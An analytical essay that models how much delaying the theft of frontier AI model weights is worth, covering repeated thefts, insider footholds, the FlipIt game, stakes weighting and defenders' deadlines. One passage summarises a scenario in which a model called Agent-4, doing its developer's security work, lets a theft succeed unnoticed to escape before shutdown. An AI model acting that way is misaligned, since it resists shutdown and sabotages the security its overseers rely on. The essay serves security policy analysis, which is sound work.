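These periods are long compared with the lags in AI. If a developer took a year to make a model and an imitator needed 70 per cent as long, the imitator would take more than eight months, even without waiting for information to leak. But Mansfield's figures describe legal imitation decades ago, and his imitators had to do research, build prototypes and set up production. A thief with the weights skips most of that, so 70 per cent is better read as an upper limit on A than as an estimate.

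The spread of imitation times is more useful than the average. For about half of the products, the imitator took either less than 40 per cent of the innovator's time or longer than the innovator had. About one product in seven cost at least as much to imitate as to invent, often because the innovator had know-how from long experience that wasn't in its patents. Similarly, a file of weights doesn't include the experience of running a large model. Lacking that experience would matter little to DeepSeek but a great deal to a criminal group, so an absorption time of one month may be suitable for DeepSeek but far too short for the criminal group.

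### Is a month of absorption worth a month of delay?

In the standard example, the worth of a theft depends only on M − D − A, so an extra month of absorption (A) saves the same 7.2 point-months as an extra month of theft delay (D). Security that holds for another month is therefore worth as much as a chip shortage that lasts another month, and a government could in principle choose whichever costs less.

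A chip shortage slows only the uses that need many chips, while a later theft delays every use. The shortage also slows the thief's own research, which lengthens M. If it adds a month to both A and M, the theft is still worth 18 point-months. If it adds one month to A and two to M, the theft is worth 25.2 point-months. The developer's overall lead still grows, because the thief's own models arrive later, but the thief has more reason to steal the weights.

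Delaying a theft by a month doesn't always delay the thief's use of the model by a month. Suppose the thief has ordered chips that will arrive on 1 April. It needs half a month to prepare the software, then another half month on the chips to adapt the model and put it to work. If it copies the weights on 1 February, the software is ready by the middle of that month, but the model can't do useful work until mid-April. If it copies them on 1 March, the model still starts work in mid-April.

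Absorption may also get faster with practice. Air & Space Forces Magazine credits the Tu-4 with bringing the whole Soviet aircraft industry up to date, so copying a second aircraft would probably have gone faster. Mansfield found that companies slow to adopt a new technique tend to switch to it faster once they start. In *Industrial Innovation in Japan and the United States*, he also found that Japanese firms developed new products faster and more cheaply than American ones, but only when the technology came from outside the firm. This suggests that absorbing other people's technology is a distinct skill, although it doesn't prove that a thief would learn it by stealing repeatedly.

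A thief who needed three months to put its first stolen model to use might need only one for a later model, because it would already have the chips, software and trained staff. Considered separately, the later theft would then be worth 18 point-months rather than 7.2. If the developer had instead added two months to D and could maintain that increase for each new model, the later theft would still be worth only 7.2.

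## When each new generation can be stolen in turn

In the standard example, the advantage from stealing one model lasts four months and totals 18 point-months. A thief who steals every generation keeps an advantage for as long as the thefts continue. It trails the developer by an average of 2.4 points instead of 7.2, and this 4.8-point improvement adds up to 57.6 point-months a year.

Four separate thefts at 18 point-months each would total 72, but the series is worth less because the thefts overlap. The copy of the April model works from 1 June, so the thief no longer needs the January copy in June, which would have been the last month it helped. Each theft in the series therefore adds 14.4 point-months.

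The first extra month of delay saves 7.2 point-months if the thief steals only once, but only 3.6 per generation if it steals every generation. The saving is smaller because a thief waiting for the April model still has the January one, so it is one step behind instead of two. But a developer that can delay every theft by that month saves 3.6 point-months four times a year.

### A chance of theft for every generation

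Most thieves would probably steal more than one generation but not all of them. The simplest model assumes that a thief steals each generation with the same probability p, regardless of whether it stole the earlier ones.

Take any one generation and ask how long after the developer finishes it the thief has a model at least as good. If the thief steals that generation, the answer is its usual lag L. If it misses that one but steals the next, it has to wait another T months. If it misses j generations in a row and then succeeds, which happens with probability p(1 − p)^j, the wait is L + jT. It never waits longer than M, because by then its other routes have brought it to the same level. So

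average lag = Σ p(1 − p)^j × min(L + jT, M), summed over j = 0, 1, 2, …

The chance that the thief's newest stolen generation is j generations old on a given day is also p(1 − p)^j. Multiplying the average lag by the rate of progress g gives the average gap in points, as it does for a thief who steals every generation.

In the standard example, the lag is two months if the thief steals the generation itself and five if it steals only the next one. If it misses both, the lag would be eight months, so the six-month cap applies. With p at 0.5, the average lag is 0.5 × 2 + 0.25 × 5 + 0.25 × 6 = 3.75 months.

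| Chance of stealing each generation | Average lag (months) | Average gap (points) | Added to the gap by one extra month of delay | Added by a second extra month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 per cent | 2.0 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 75 per cent | 2.8 | 3.4 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| 50 per cent | 3.75 | 4.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 25 per cent | 4.8 | 5.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 10 per cent | 5.5 | 6.6 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| 0 | 6.0 | 7.2 | 0 | 0 |

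Halving the chance of theft from 100 to 50 per cent raises the average lag from 2 months to 3.75, so it is worth the same as 1.75 months of delay on every generation. Halving the chance would be worth more if the thief had no other way of getting better models. A thief misses (1 − p)/p generations on average before it succeeds, so without the cap its average lag would be L + T(1 − p)/p. At p = 0.5 the thief misses one generation on average, which adds three months to the lag. If M were 13 months, the estimate for a China that could not distill American models, halving the chance of theft would be worth 2.75 months.

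Nobody knows what p is for any developer. As a reference point, Dean's security levels require a 95 per cent chance of withstanding an attacker for two months. If the risk is constant, a developer that only just met that standard would have about 7 per cent of its generations stolen during the three months when each was its newest. Its lead over that attacker would average about 5.6 months out of a possible six.

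The model allows one theft attempt per generation, with a fixed delay if it succeeds. A real thief who failed in the first month would probably try again in the second, so some generations that the model counts as not stolen would be stolen late. This matters little for an attacker who nearly always fails. For a persistent attacker, p has to be read as the chance of getting a copy about as early as the standard example assumes, and the average lag is somewhat shorter than the table shows.

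### What one more month of delay adds

The last two columns of the table come from a short formula. A little extra delay lengthens the wait L + jT only where that wait is still below M. Let k be the number of values of j for which it is. The chance that the thief's wait is one of these is p + p(1 − p) + … for k terms, which adds up to 1 − (1 − p)^k. A small extra delay on every generation therefore widens the average gap by

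g × [1 − (1 − p)^k] points for each month of delay.

The part in brackets is the chance that the thief is relying on a stolen model. A thief that isn't relying on one is no worse off if thefts take longer.

In the standard example k is 2, because the waits of two and five months are below the cap and the wait of eight isn't. An extra month is therefore worth 1.2 points if the thief always succeeds, 0.9 if it succeeds half the time and 0.23 if it succeeds one time in ten. That month raises the five-month wait to six, which is the cap. Further delay helps only with the generations that the thief steals directly, so the second extra month adds only g × p.

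Delay is therefore worth most where prevention is weakest. If every generation is certain to be stolen, an extra month of delay is worth as much as cutting the chance of theft from 100 to about 70 per cent. If the chance starts at 50 per cent, the extra month is worth as much as a cut to 32 per cent, and if it starts at 10 per cent, a cut to 6. A developer that can't keep a state out at all may find it much easier to add a month of delay than to cut the chance of theft by 30 percentage points. The choice is less obvious for a developer that already stops nine attempts in ten.

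These figures agree with the earlier ones for a single theft. When p is 10 per cent, an extra month of delay saves 0.23 points in every month, or about 0.7 point-months per generation. One generation in ten is stolen, so the saving is about 6.8 point-months per stolen model, close to the 7.2 for a thief who steals only once.

### Thefts that come in runs

The weakest assumption is that each theft is independent of the last. A thief who has found a way into the developer's network or recruited an employee may still have that access when the next model is ready.

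Dean's forecast gives an idea of how long insiders might last. He assumed that 5 of the 1,000 people with privileged access at the leading American company were leaking secrets to China at the end of 2024, and that this would rise to 20 out of 2,000 by the end of 2026. In his forecast, the company reduces the number of people with access to 200 by August 2027, but one of them is still a spy. Ten participants at a security workshop, when polled, put the chance that at least one of 200 top researchers on an American government project would be a spy or coerced at 51 per cent on average, even if the project tried to avoid it.

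If each researcher is equally likely to be compromised, that answer implies a chance of about 0.36 per cent per person. A project with 100 researchers would then have a 30 per cent chance of containing a spy, and one with 2,000 would almost certainly have several. The poll was tiny, and the people in Dean's count have access to research secrets but may not all be able to copy the weights. Still, an insider who can help with one theft can probably help with the next.

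The table below compares four patterns in the standard example. In all of them the thief steals half of all generations on average.

| Pattern | Chance after a theft | Chance after a miss | Average lag (months) | Added to the gap by one extra month of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer tightens security after a theft and relaxes after a miss | 20 per cent | 80 per cent | 3.6 | 1.08 |
| Independent thefts | 50 per cent | 50 per cent | 3.75 | 0.9 |
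| A foothold that usually lasts | 80 per cent | 20 per cent | 3.9 | 0.72 |
| Everything or nothing, with even odds | 100 per cent | 0 | 4.0 | 0.6 |

The average lag barely changes from the top row to the bottom, but the value of delay falls by almost half. When thefts alternate with misses, the thief nearly always has a fairly recent stolen model, so delaying a theft nearly always sets it back. When the thief gets everything or nothing, there is an even chance that it is relying on its own work, in which case delay achieves nothing.

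The bottom row also describes someone who doesn't know how good a developer's security is. If a government thinks the developer is equally likely to have no effective security or perfect security, it should value a month of delay at 0.6 points, though the same odds would give 0.9 if each theft succeeded or failed independently. Finding out which is true would be useful, because the month is worth 1.2 points in one case and nothing in the other.

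A thief who wants lasting access may accept some delay. Suppose a fast theft sets off an alarm and the developer locks the thief out for good, while a slow, quiet theft takes a month longer and goes unnoticed. The fast theft is worth 18 point-months and the slow one only 10.8, but the thief can repeat the slow theft on the next generation, for a total of 21.6. A limit on outgoing traffic that pushes the thief towards the slow method therefore reduces the thief's gain by 7.2 point-months on the first model, but could add more than that later unless the developer uses the extra time to find the intruder.

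### When a theft makes the next one harder

Detection should break up the runs. Banerjee thinks that attackers might get only "one chance", although he wouldn't be surprised if they got many.

Suppose the thief has a 50 per cent chance of stealing a generation if it failed to steal the previous one, but only a 10 per cent chance if it succeeded, because the developer guards the next generation more closely after a theft. The thief then steals about 36 per cent of generations instead of 50 per cent, and its average lag rises from 3.75 months to 4.25. One generation of extra vigilance after each theft therefore adds about half a month of delay.

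But somebody has to notice the theft and act on it. The ten participants in the workshop poll gave a 46.9 per cent chance that the American government would learn within a month of a theft by a state in 2027. If the government found out that China had stolen a model with a perfect score on Cybench, a set of hacking problems, they gave a 32.8 per cent chance that it would intervene urgently and bring security up to level 5, the standard for defending against the strongest states, within six months. Multiplying the two gives about a 15 per cent chance of both, though the questions weren't designed to be combined.

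If only 15 per cent of thefts led to the tightening in the example above, the average lag would rise by about a tenth of a month instead of half a month. This is probably too pessimistic, because a company could improve its security a good deal without reaching level 5. Dean expected the government to find out about a theft within a month. But he allowed twelve months for reaching level 5, and in that time the developer in the standard example finishes four generations. A thief who kept its foothold throughout could take all of them.

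### Why the thief in AI 2027 steals only once

In the AI 2027 scenario, for which Dean wrote his forecast, China steals one model, Agent-2, early in 2027 but neither of its two main successors. In an online discussion, a reader doubted that a determined state with insiders already in place would stop there. One of the scenario's authors replied that a further theft was very plausible and that whether to include one had been a toss-up.

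The author settled on a single theft for two main reasons. First, the company and the national security agencies could quickly and cheaply make a second theft harder, in particular by making it take longer to prepare. Second, China was only two or three months behind through 2027, so it would have gained too little from another stolen model to justify a harder theft.

The models here support both reasons. If the thief's own lag is three months, a theft in the standard example is worth only 3.6 point-months. It is worth nothing if copying alone takes three months.

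The argument from China's short lag is weaker than it looks, though, because the lag is measured in months, and the frontier could come to move further in each month. In Dean's forecast, AI speeds up the leading company's research fivefold by April 2027. If the frontier then moved five times as fast as in the standard example, each month of lag would be worth 6 points instead of 1.2, and a theft that gained China one month would be worth as much as one that gains it five months today. The first theft may also be part of the reason the lag is short, if China used Agent-2 in its own research.

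Someone who commented on the scenario before its release explained why a second theft would be harder. The next model, Agent-3, is a file of about ten terabytes, and the company closes many of the fast internet connections out of its data centres. A similar theft would then take more than three months. A much larger operation might still succeed, but in the story American intelligence is confident it would notice the preparations.

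This commenter has since become less optimistic about limits on uploads, because developers have moved towards smaller models with more reinforcement learning (training by trial and error on tasks) and thieves may be able to compress what they take. They now guess that China would have stolen at least the results of that later training again, and probably the full weights too. Smaller models take less time to upload under the same limit. Dean expected frontier models to shrink from ten terabytes in April 2027 to five in December, so a limit that delayed the theft of the larger file by three months would delay the smaller one by only a month and a half. The developer would have to keep lowering the limit to preserve the delay.

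The commenter also pointed out that the scenario has only three main models before December 2027, when the company's security becomes very good, so stealing two would mean stealing most of them. With so few generations, the long-run averages above are a poor guide, but the chance of each outcome is easy to calculate. If the thefts were independent, the chance of exactly one success in three would be 3p(1 − p)², which is at most about 44 per cent. China stealing exactly one model is therefore the most likely outcome only if p is somewhere around a third, or if the first theft makes the others harder.

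By contrast, China steals two generations of model in a later story from the same group, the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026). It again takes Agent-2 early in 2027, and the White House adds military and intelligence staff to the companies' security teams. Attempts at theft still become common, and in October China gets Agent-4 by a similar method, this time with the model's help. Agent-4 does much of the company's cybersecurity work and wants to escape before its developer shuts it down, so it lets the next attempt succeed, and nobody notices the theft.

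Neither story is evidence of what a real thief could do. But in the later one the insider is the model itself, so extra guards and background checks wouldn't remove the thief's access. If developers give their own models more of the security work, successive thefts could be linked in a way that Dean's counts of compromised employees don't include.

### A game of repeated takeover

*FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) analyses a contest of this kind, in which an attacker and a defender compete for control of one resource, such as a password or a server. Either player can take control at any time by making a move, but each move has a cost. Neither sees the other's moves, and a player finds out who was in control only by moving. Each tries to hold the resource for as long as possible while limiting the cost of its moves.

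If both players move at regular intervals from a random starting point, the player with the higher cost per move makes no net gain in equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing its pace. Suppose a move costs the defender the value of one day of control and the attacker the value of a day and a half. In equilibrium, the defender moves every three days and the attacker every four and a half. The attacker is in control a third of the time, but its moves cost as much as that control is worth. The defender is in control the other two thirds of the time, and its moves cost only half of what that control is worth.

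If the defender moved any faster, the attacker would do best to give up. On average, it would hold the resource for less than half of each three-day interval, which is less than the day and a half of control needed to justify a move. The game's main practical lesson is that a defender can make the attacker quit by moving fast enough, but this works only if each move places little burden on the defender.

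A new generation resembles a defender's move because it puts the developer back in front and the thief has to steal again, but the thief keeps the old copy. In key rotation, which van Dijk and colleagues discuss, an organisation regularly replaces its cryptographic keys so that a stolen key is no use for messages sent under the next one. A stolen model, by contrast, keeps much of its value when the next generation arrives. In the standard example, it is still 3.6 points better than what the thief would otherwise have.

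So a developer can't deter a thief just by releasing models more often. If the frontier rises at the same average rate but in ever smaller steps, the value of a single theft falls from 18 point-months towards a limit of 9.6, the figure for smooth progress. A thief who can steal a model for less than 9.6 point-months will keep trying.

The game describes the thief's access better than the weights, because a developer can take back access by replacing passwords and keys, rebuilding servers and removing people's permissions. Suppose a thief who is locked out has a 30 per cent chance of getting back in time to copy each new generation, and then copies every generation until the developer next locks it out. If the developer never does, the thief will eventually be inside for good and trail by only two months. If the developer locks the thief out just before every second generation, the average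 lag is 4.2 months. Doing so before every generation raises the lag only to 4.6 months, so the less frequent schedule already provides most of the benefit.

However, a thief may learn the schedule. In *Defending Against the Unknown Enemy*, Bowers, van Dijk and colleagues show that a defender who moves at predictable times loses control almost completely to an attacker who can see when the last move was, because the attacker can move right after each of the defender's moves. They criticise the common rule that employees must change their passwords every 90 days, and recommend random intervals. Against such an attacker, a defender with randomly timed moves keeps a net benefit of 0.13 (where 1 would be permanent control at no cost) if moves cost both sides the same, and 0.75 if the attacker's cost four times as much. Adding a fixed wait before each random interval raises these figures to 0.15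 and 0.85.

Outsiders can partly guess the schedule of a developer with a new model every three months. The developer would probably do best to clear out its systems shortly before each training run ends and also at some random times. Bowers and colleagues also suggest splitting a secret across several servers so that an attacker has to control all of them, which multiplies the effort each theft takes. Splitting is easier for a stored copy of the weights than for a model that is answering questions all day.

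Clearing out intruders has one more advantage over releasing a new model, because a developer doesn't learn who has the previous model by releasing the next one. In the game, a player who moves learns who was in control beforehand. A developer that rebuilds its servers and checks the old ones may likewise find signs of an intruder, and so learn whether it faces occasional thefts or a continuous run of them.

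## How the stakes are weighted over time

The totals so far count a point of capability equally in every month. The stakes weight w(t) changes how much each month counts by multiplying the gap at each date, so a month with a weight of 2 counts double and a month with a weight of 0 doesn't count.

A constant weight is a strong assumption. It implies that a thief's extra 3.6 points are equally harmful in a quiet month and in the middle of a war, and before and after hospitals and power companies strengthen their defences.

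### Four ways to weight the same theft

In the standard example, the stolen copy gives the thief 7.2 extra points in March and 3.6 in each of the next three months. The table applies four weights to that theft.

| What counts | Worth of the theft | Removed by the first month of delay | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every month equally | 18 | 7.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Later months more (1 in March, 1.75 in June) | 23.4 | 7.2 | 4.5 | 5.4 | 6.3 |
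| Only May | 3.6 | 0 | 0 | 3.6 | 0 |
| Only having a model as good as the January one | 4 months of access | 1 month | 1 month | 1 month | 1 month |

The first three rows are in weighted point-months. Their totals depend on the scale chosen for the weight, so comparing the pattern along each row is more useful.

In the second row, the weight rises by 0.25 a month, perhaps because AI is doing more of the world's work. The first month of delay is still the most valuable, and would remain so unless June counted more than twice as much as March. A rising weight matters more when comparing model generations. If it rises steeply, a developer with a defence that works only once would do better to save it for a later model.

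The third row describes a short critical period. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) sets out the belief that, beyond a certain point, a leader in AI could keep or widen its lead indefinitely. If that point came in May, a thief's gains in March and June would hardly matter.

The last row treats danger as a threshold that a model either reaches or doesn't. Some safety commitments work this way, such as the approach the Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes, in which a company or regulator chooses a tripwire so that only models that pose a particular danger, such as spreading expertise in weapons of mass destruction, require costly precautions. A weight that depends only on the date can't represent this, so the calculation counts 1 for each month in which the thief has a good enough model and 0 for every other month. The theft gives the thief four extra months of access, from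 month 2 to month 6, and each month of delay removes a quarter of them.

That result assumes the January model is the first to reach the dangerous level. If the previous October's model had already reached it, the thief would have reached that level on 1 April without stealing, and the theft would add only one month of access. If the model from the July before that had reached it, the theft would add no extra access.

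### When months of delay stop adding up

If only May counts, a thief whose copy works from 1 May benefits as much as one whose copy works from 1 March, so those two months of delay are worth nothing. A further month of delay, to 1 June, would deny the thief the entire benefit.

The weighting changes how security measures combine. Suppose a limit on outgoing traffic delays the theft by two months, a better check on employees delays it by one, and the two delays add up. If every month has the same weight, the traffic limit alone saves 10.8 point-months, the check alone saves 7.2, and together they save 14.4, so each measure makes the other less valuable. If only May counts, each alone saves nothing but together they save all 3.6 point-months, so a developer that assessed them one at a time would reject both.

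The weighting can also make an unreliable delay better than a reliable one. If every month counts equally, a certain two-month delay is better than an even chance of a four-month delay or none. If only May counts, the certain delay saves nothing, while the unreliable one has an even chance of saving all 3.6.

### Nevo's objection

Nevo, the RAND researcher, accepts that a stolen model loses value in competition between countries once better models overtake it. But he worries most about someone using the model to do something terrible, and when it comes to that risk, he doesn't care that the developer has a better model a few months later.

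1. A model can enable a terrible act that the thief could not otherwise carry out.
2. Someone with access to the stolen copy wants to carry out that act.
3. Better models elsewhere do not make the act much harder or less harmful.
4. The stolen copy therefore remains dangerous after the developer's next release.

If this is right, being overtaken protects only relative advantage.

Researchers disagree about whether models can already enable such acts. In Lawfare, a former OpenAI researcher who led its work on dangerous capabilities writes that Anthropic could not rule out that one of its models would significantly help ordinary people obtain and use biological weapons. He concludes that we can no longer count on AI being too weak to be dangerous. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reply, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*,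 that a biological attack also requires materials, specialised equipment and practical skill, so a model may remove only one of several obstacles.

Some thieves would be more likely than others to want to carry out the act. A state that steals a model to help its economy has little reason to start a pandemic, but it might guard its copy less carefully than the developer did, and others could then steal it.

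The claim that better models don't help defenders is probably the most important, and it seems stronger for biology than for software. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) points out that even a very capable protein predictor may not easily find cures for toxic agents designed with a somewhat weaker one. For software, Kapoor and Narayanan note that tools for finding flaws have outperformed people for years and have been freely available. Defenders used these tools too, and had better access than attackers to the systems they were testing.

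However, a flaw remains exploitable until the patch is installed. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) warns that critical infrastructure can go unpatched for years or even decades, because some systems can't stop running and others depend on software whose maker has gone out of business. A power station might therefore stay vulnerable even if a newer model could write the patch in an afternoon.

Helen Toner takes a middle position in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She distinguishes policies aimed at the frontier from policies aimed at a fixed level of capability, such as the ability to help a novice break into the power grid. A fixed level gets cheaper to reach every year, however far the frontier has moved. She thinks using the best models to defend against weaker ones can work to some extent in some cases, but only as part of a wider effort to prepare.

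### The defenders' deadline

Delay still has value under Nevo's argument, because a group that gets the model later has less time to use it before defences are ready. That value depends on when the defenders are ready, and not directly on the developer's next release.

Suppose a destructive group steals the January model and has no other way to get the capability before 1 June, when the defences against it will be complete. The table shows the chance of an attack before June for a patient group, which has a 10 per cent chance of attacking in each month it has the model, and for an impatient group, which has an 80 per cent chance.

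| Copy works from | Months before the defences are ready | Chance of attack by the patient group | Chance of attack by the impatient group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | 3 | 27 per cent | 99 per cent |
| 1 April | 2 | 19 per cent | 96 per cent |
| 1 May | 1 | 10 per cent | 80 per cent |
| 1 June | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each month of delay removes 8 to 10 percentage points of risk from the patient group. Against the impatient group, the first month removes only 3 points and the last removes 80. A short delay therefore helps little against a thief who will act at once, unless the defences are nearly finished.

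Moving the developer's next release from April to May would not change the table, but moving the defenders' date would change it a lot. If the defences were ready on 1 May, one month of delay would reduce the impatient group's chance of attacking from 96 per cent to 80, and two months would reduce it to zero.

Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when a dangerous capability first appears at the frontier and when it becomes widely available. People can use this time to teach the owners of critical infrastructure about coming attacks, build better tools for defence, stockpile protective equipment and screen orders for synthetic DNA. She offers these as illustrations because she is not an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity. The buffer gets longer if the capability spreads later or people anticipate it sooner.

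A theft shortens the buffer, possibly without anyone noticing. 80,000 Hours advises people to expect whatever worries them about the best American model to arrive from China about six months later. David Sacks, until recently the White House's AI adviser, warned that Chinese models could have advanced cyber capabilities within six months, according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House AI czar says US, China could find AI common ground*. If an American model appeared on 1 January, a network owner following the six-month estimate would prepare for 1 July. If a thief had that model working on 1 March, the owner would be four months late.

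In practice neither side's date is certain. Commey gives a formula for a race between selected defenders, who have early access to a model, and adversaries looking for a substitute. If the defenders finish at a rate of μ a year and the adversaries succeed at a rate of λ a year, the chance that the defenders finish first and within τ years is

μ / (μ + λ) × [1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)].

With no deadline, the part in brackets equals 1 and the chance is μ/(μ + λ). The table applies the formula to an adversary whose other routes succeed at a rate of 0.5 a year. Theft adds 1 a year when it is possible. The defenders take either five months on average, as in Commey's illustrative baseline, or two years.

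| | Chance that defenders finish first if they take 5 months on average | If they take 2 years on average |
|---|---|---|
| Theft is possible from the start | 63 per cent | 25 per cent |
| The developer rules out theft for six months | 79 per cent | 35 per cent |
| The developer rules out theft permanently | 83 per cent | 50 per cent |

Six months without theft brings quick defenders more than three quarters of the benefit of preventing it permanently, and slow defenders about two fifths. In Commey's own, bleaker example, defenders need two years on average and adversaries only three months. A full year reserved for the defenders then gives them an 11 per cent chance of finishing first. Unlimited time barely raises that chance, because the adversaries will almost certainly have found a substitute by the end of the first year.

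Preparation can also reduce the harm a capability does after it has spread. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argue for such adaptation alongside attempts to control which models exist and who has them. In the calculation, adaptation lowers the stakes weight itself. Kapoor and Narayanan go further, arguing that if restrictions can gain only a few months, strengthening defences should be the urgent priority. They also accept that giving defenders early warning of new capabilities could help.

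Delay and preparation work best together. If nobody uses the extra months to prepare, delaying the theft mostly postpones the danger.

### Does a lead of a few months matter at all?

In June 2026 Sacks said on the television programme *Kudlow*, "We're only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts" (reported in Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*). He was arguing against heavy regulation of AI companies, but his point applies equally to theft, which could also shorten the lead.

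A year earlier, Sacks had put China three to six months behind the US and warned against excessive regulation, according to *China is only 3-6 months behind US in AI, Trump official says* (Alper, 2025). Over that year, his estimate of the lead grew by about three months, but his conclusion stayed the same. 80,000 Hours adds that Sacks pushed to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's foreign sales while he was in the White House, which seems inconsistent with a belief that every month matters.

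In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would need to be before it could slow down. Nobody had a clear answer, and the policies she looked at seemed to assume that a larger lead is always better. That assumption resembles a constant weight, under which another month of lead is worth having no matter how long the lead already is.

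Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whom Qian quotes, wants democracies to stay as far ahead as possible so that they have "breathing room" to slow down and develop AI more carefully. A lead of six months would allow up to six months of slowing. If a thief stole every generation of models with a two-month lag, only two months of slowing would be possible. Each extra month of delay would add one month back, so on this view every month counts.

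Others want the lead to overpower rivals. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that this is doubtful, because no single step in capability may be enough to give a decisive advantage, and rivals able to steal the weights and use them well could keep catching up.

The value of delay depends heavily on how large a lead the developer needs for a decisive advantage. In the standard example, the theft cuts the developer's lead from two steps to none in March and to one from April to June. If a one-step lead were decisive, the developer would lose its advantage for one month, and delaying the theft by a month would prevent the entire loss. If two steps were needed, it would lose the advantage for four months. If three were needed, it would never have had the advantage, so delaying the theft would not preserve it.

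Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* argues that the AI race has no finish line. It describes AI as a field that develops continuously in many directions, and notes that the American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years. Although this is only one historical case, it is a reason to be cautious about assuming that a six-month lead would become permanent.

Another objection is that adopting a technology widely matters more than having the most advanced version. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, told ChinaTalk that he focuses on economic power because a country can convert it into military strength. He argues in his book that this power comes from spreading a general-purpose technology throughout the economy. According to UBS's summary of the book, Britain led early in steam power but later lost ground to the United States and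 Germany.

Recorded Future's *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025) agrees that adoption will very likely decide who benefits most from AI, but it finds no clear leader in adoption. One reason is that the answer depends on whether one counts the share of people who use AI or the total number of users. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* cites a Microsoft estimate from November 2025 that 26.3 per cent of working-age Americans use AI, compared with 15.4 per cent in China. Those percentages come to about 58 million Americans and 150 million Chinese.

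Foreign users may not be looking for the best model. Munga (2026), in *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa*, says African developers choose a model on practical grounds, including whether they can afford and access it. A cheap six-month-old model may suit them better than a new one.

If adoption over many years decides the contest, a single theft matters very little. The thief's gain of 18 point-months averages 0.15 points over ten years. A thief who stole every model generation would be 4.8 points better off throughout, which could matter. But selling access to a stolen model would risk exposing the theft, so the thief might struggle to spread the benefits widely.

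The argument that AI will be adopted slowly is a good reason not to treat a four-month lead as decisive for a national economy, but it is much weaker for attacks. Kapoor and Narayanan, who expect AI to spread slowly, point out that an attacker doesn't need to go through slow organisational adoption.

### Discounting

Discounting gives later months less weight, as in Commey's weight of e^(−ρt). This can be because people care less about the distant future, or because something such as a treaty or a technical breakthrough may make a lead irrelevant before then.

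Discounting makes little difference over a few months. At 5 per cent a year, the theft in the standard example is worth 17.7 point-months instead of 18 when discounted to 1 January. At Commey's illustrative rate of 35 per cent a year, it is worth 16.2, and the first month of delay still removes about two fifths of that.

Discounting matters more when a delay only postpones a danger. If the defenders will never be ready and an attack will eventually come whatever the developer does, delaying the whole danger by four months reduces its discounted harm by 11 per cent at Commey's rate and by less than 2 per cent at a 5 per cent rate.

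The discount rate also matters when comparing this year's thefts with later ones, though it matters less than the growth in stakes if they are rising fast. At Commey's rate, a point-month a year from now counts for 30 per cent less than one today. But if the stakes doubled every four months, they would be eight times as high by then, and the point-month would still count for more than five times as much as one today after discounting.

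### When nobody knows the critical month

The all-or-nothing result for May depends on knowing that May is the critical month. If the critical month is instead equally likely to be March, April, May or June, each has an expected weight of a quarter. The theft is then worth 4.5 point-months on average. The first month of delay removes 1.8 of those, and each of the next three removes 0.9.

These are the constant-weight figures divided by four. If all that matters is having access to the January model's level in the critical month, each month of delay removes a quarter of the thief's expected benefit. A constant weight is therefore reasonable for someone who thinks there will be a critical month but has no idea when. The traffic limit and the employee check are each worth something on their own again.

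The range has to cover the months in which the theft would help. If the critical month were equally likely to be April, May or June, but couldn't be March, the first month of delay would be worth nothing and each of the next three would be worth 1.2 point-months. If it were equally likely to be any of the 24 months from January, the chance that it fell while the thief was ahead of its own no-theft path would be only one in six. The relative values of successive months of delay would be the same as with a constant weight, but the theft would be worth only 0.75 point-months.

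Uncertainty about when the defenders will be ready has the same smoothing effect. Against a group that would attack as soon as its copy worked, a delay helps only if the defenders finish first. If the defenders are equally likely to finish at any time between 1 March and 1 July, each month of delay adds 25 percentage points to the chance that they finish before the attack.

With two months of delay and a critical month equally likely to be any of the four, the average combines an even chance that the delay protects the developer completely with an even chance that it achieves nothing. If evidence later pointed to May, the third month of delay would again account for all of the value. A developer would therefore benefit from still being able to add a month at short notice.

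## When the stolen model speeds up the thief's own research

The figure of 18 point-months for the standard theft assumes that the theft doesn't affect the thief's own research. But AI companies increasingly use their models to do AI research, and a thief would probably do the same with a stolen one. The theft could then keep helping the thief long after the stolen model is out of date.

### What the weights teach and what they can do

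Banerjee thinks a thief would learn little about research from the weights, which reveal little beyond the model's architecture. But if the developer had trained the model on internal documents, or let it keep learning while in use, he thinks a thief could extract trade secrets by questioning the copy. A reader of his post doubts this, because today's frontier models can't explain all the methods used to build them, but thinks the weights might still reveal parts of the design and some of the training data.

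Banerjee thinks that using a stolen, unreleased model that made AI research five times as fast could help a lagging country leap ahead. *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, makes a similar argument and adds that a stolen model could write training data for China's next generation of models. Neither estimates how much time a thief would gain.

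### How much the lag shrinks

A short formula gives a first estimate. On the day the copy starts to work, the thief is still M − L months of its own research away from matching it. If the copy makes that research m times as fast, the work takes (M − L)/m months instead, which saves

(M − L) × (1 − 1/m) months.

The stolen copy stops speeding up the thief's research once the thief's own model is as good. But all the thief's later models still arrive earlier, by the amount of time the copy saved.

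In the standard example, M − L is four months. If m is 1.25, the thief does four months of research in 3.2 months and matches the January model around 7 June instead of 1 July. The thief's own lag falls from 6 months to 5.2. At 1.2 points a month, the 0.8 months saved are worth an average of 0.96 points in every later month, or 11.5 point-months over the year from 1 July. The table adds this to the 18 point-months from using the copy directly.

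| Date of the copy | Direct use (point-months) | Faster research, counted for one year | Total | Removed by the latest month of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 February | 18 | 11.5 | 29.5 | |
| 1 March | 10.8 | 8.6 | 19.4 | 10.1 |
| 1 April | 7.2 | 5.8 | 13.0 | 6.5 |
| 1 May | 3.6 | 2.9 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
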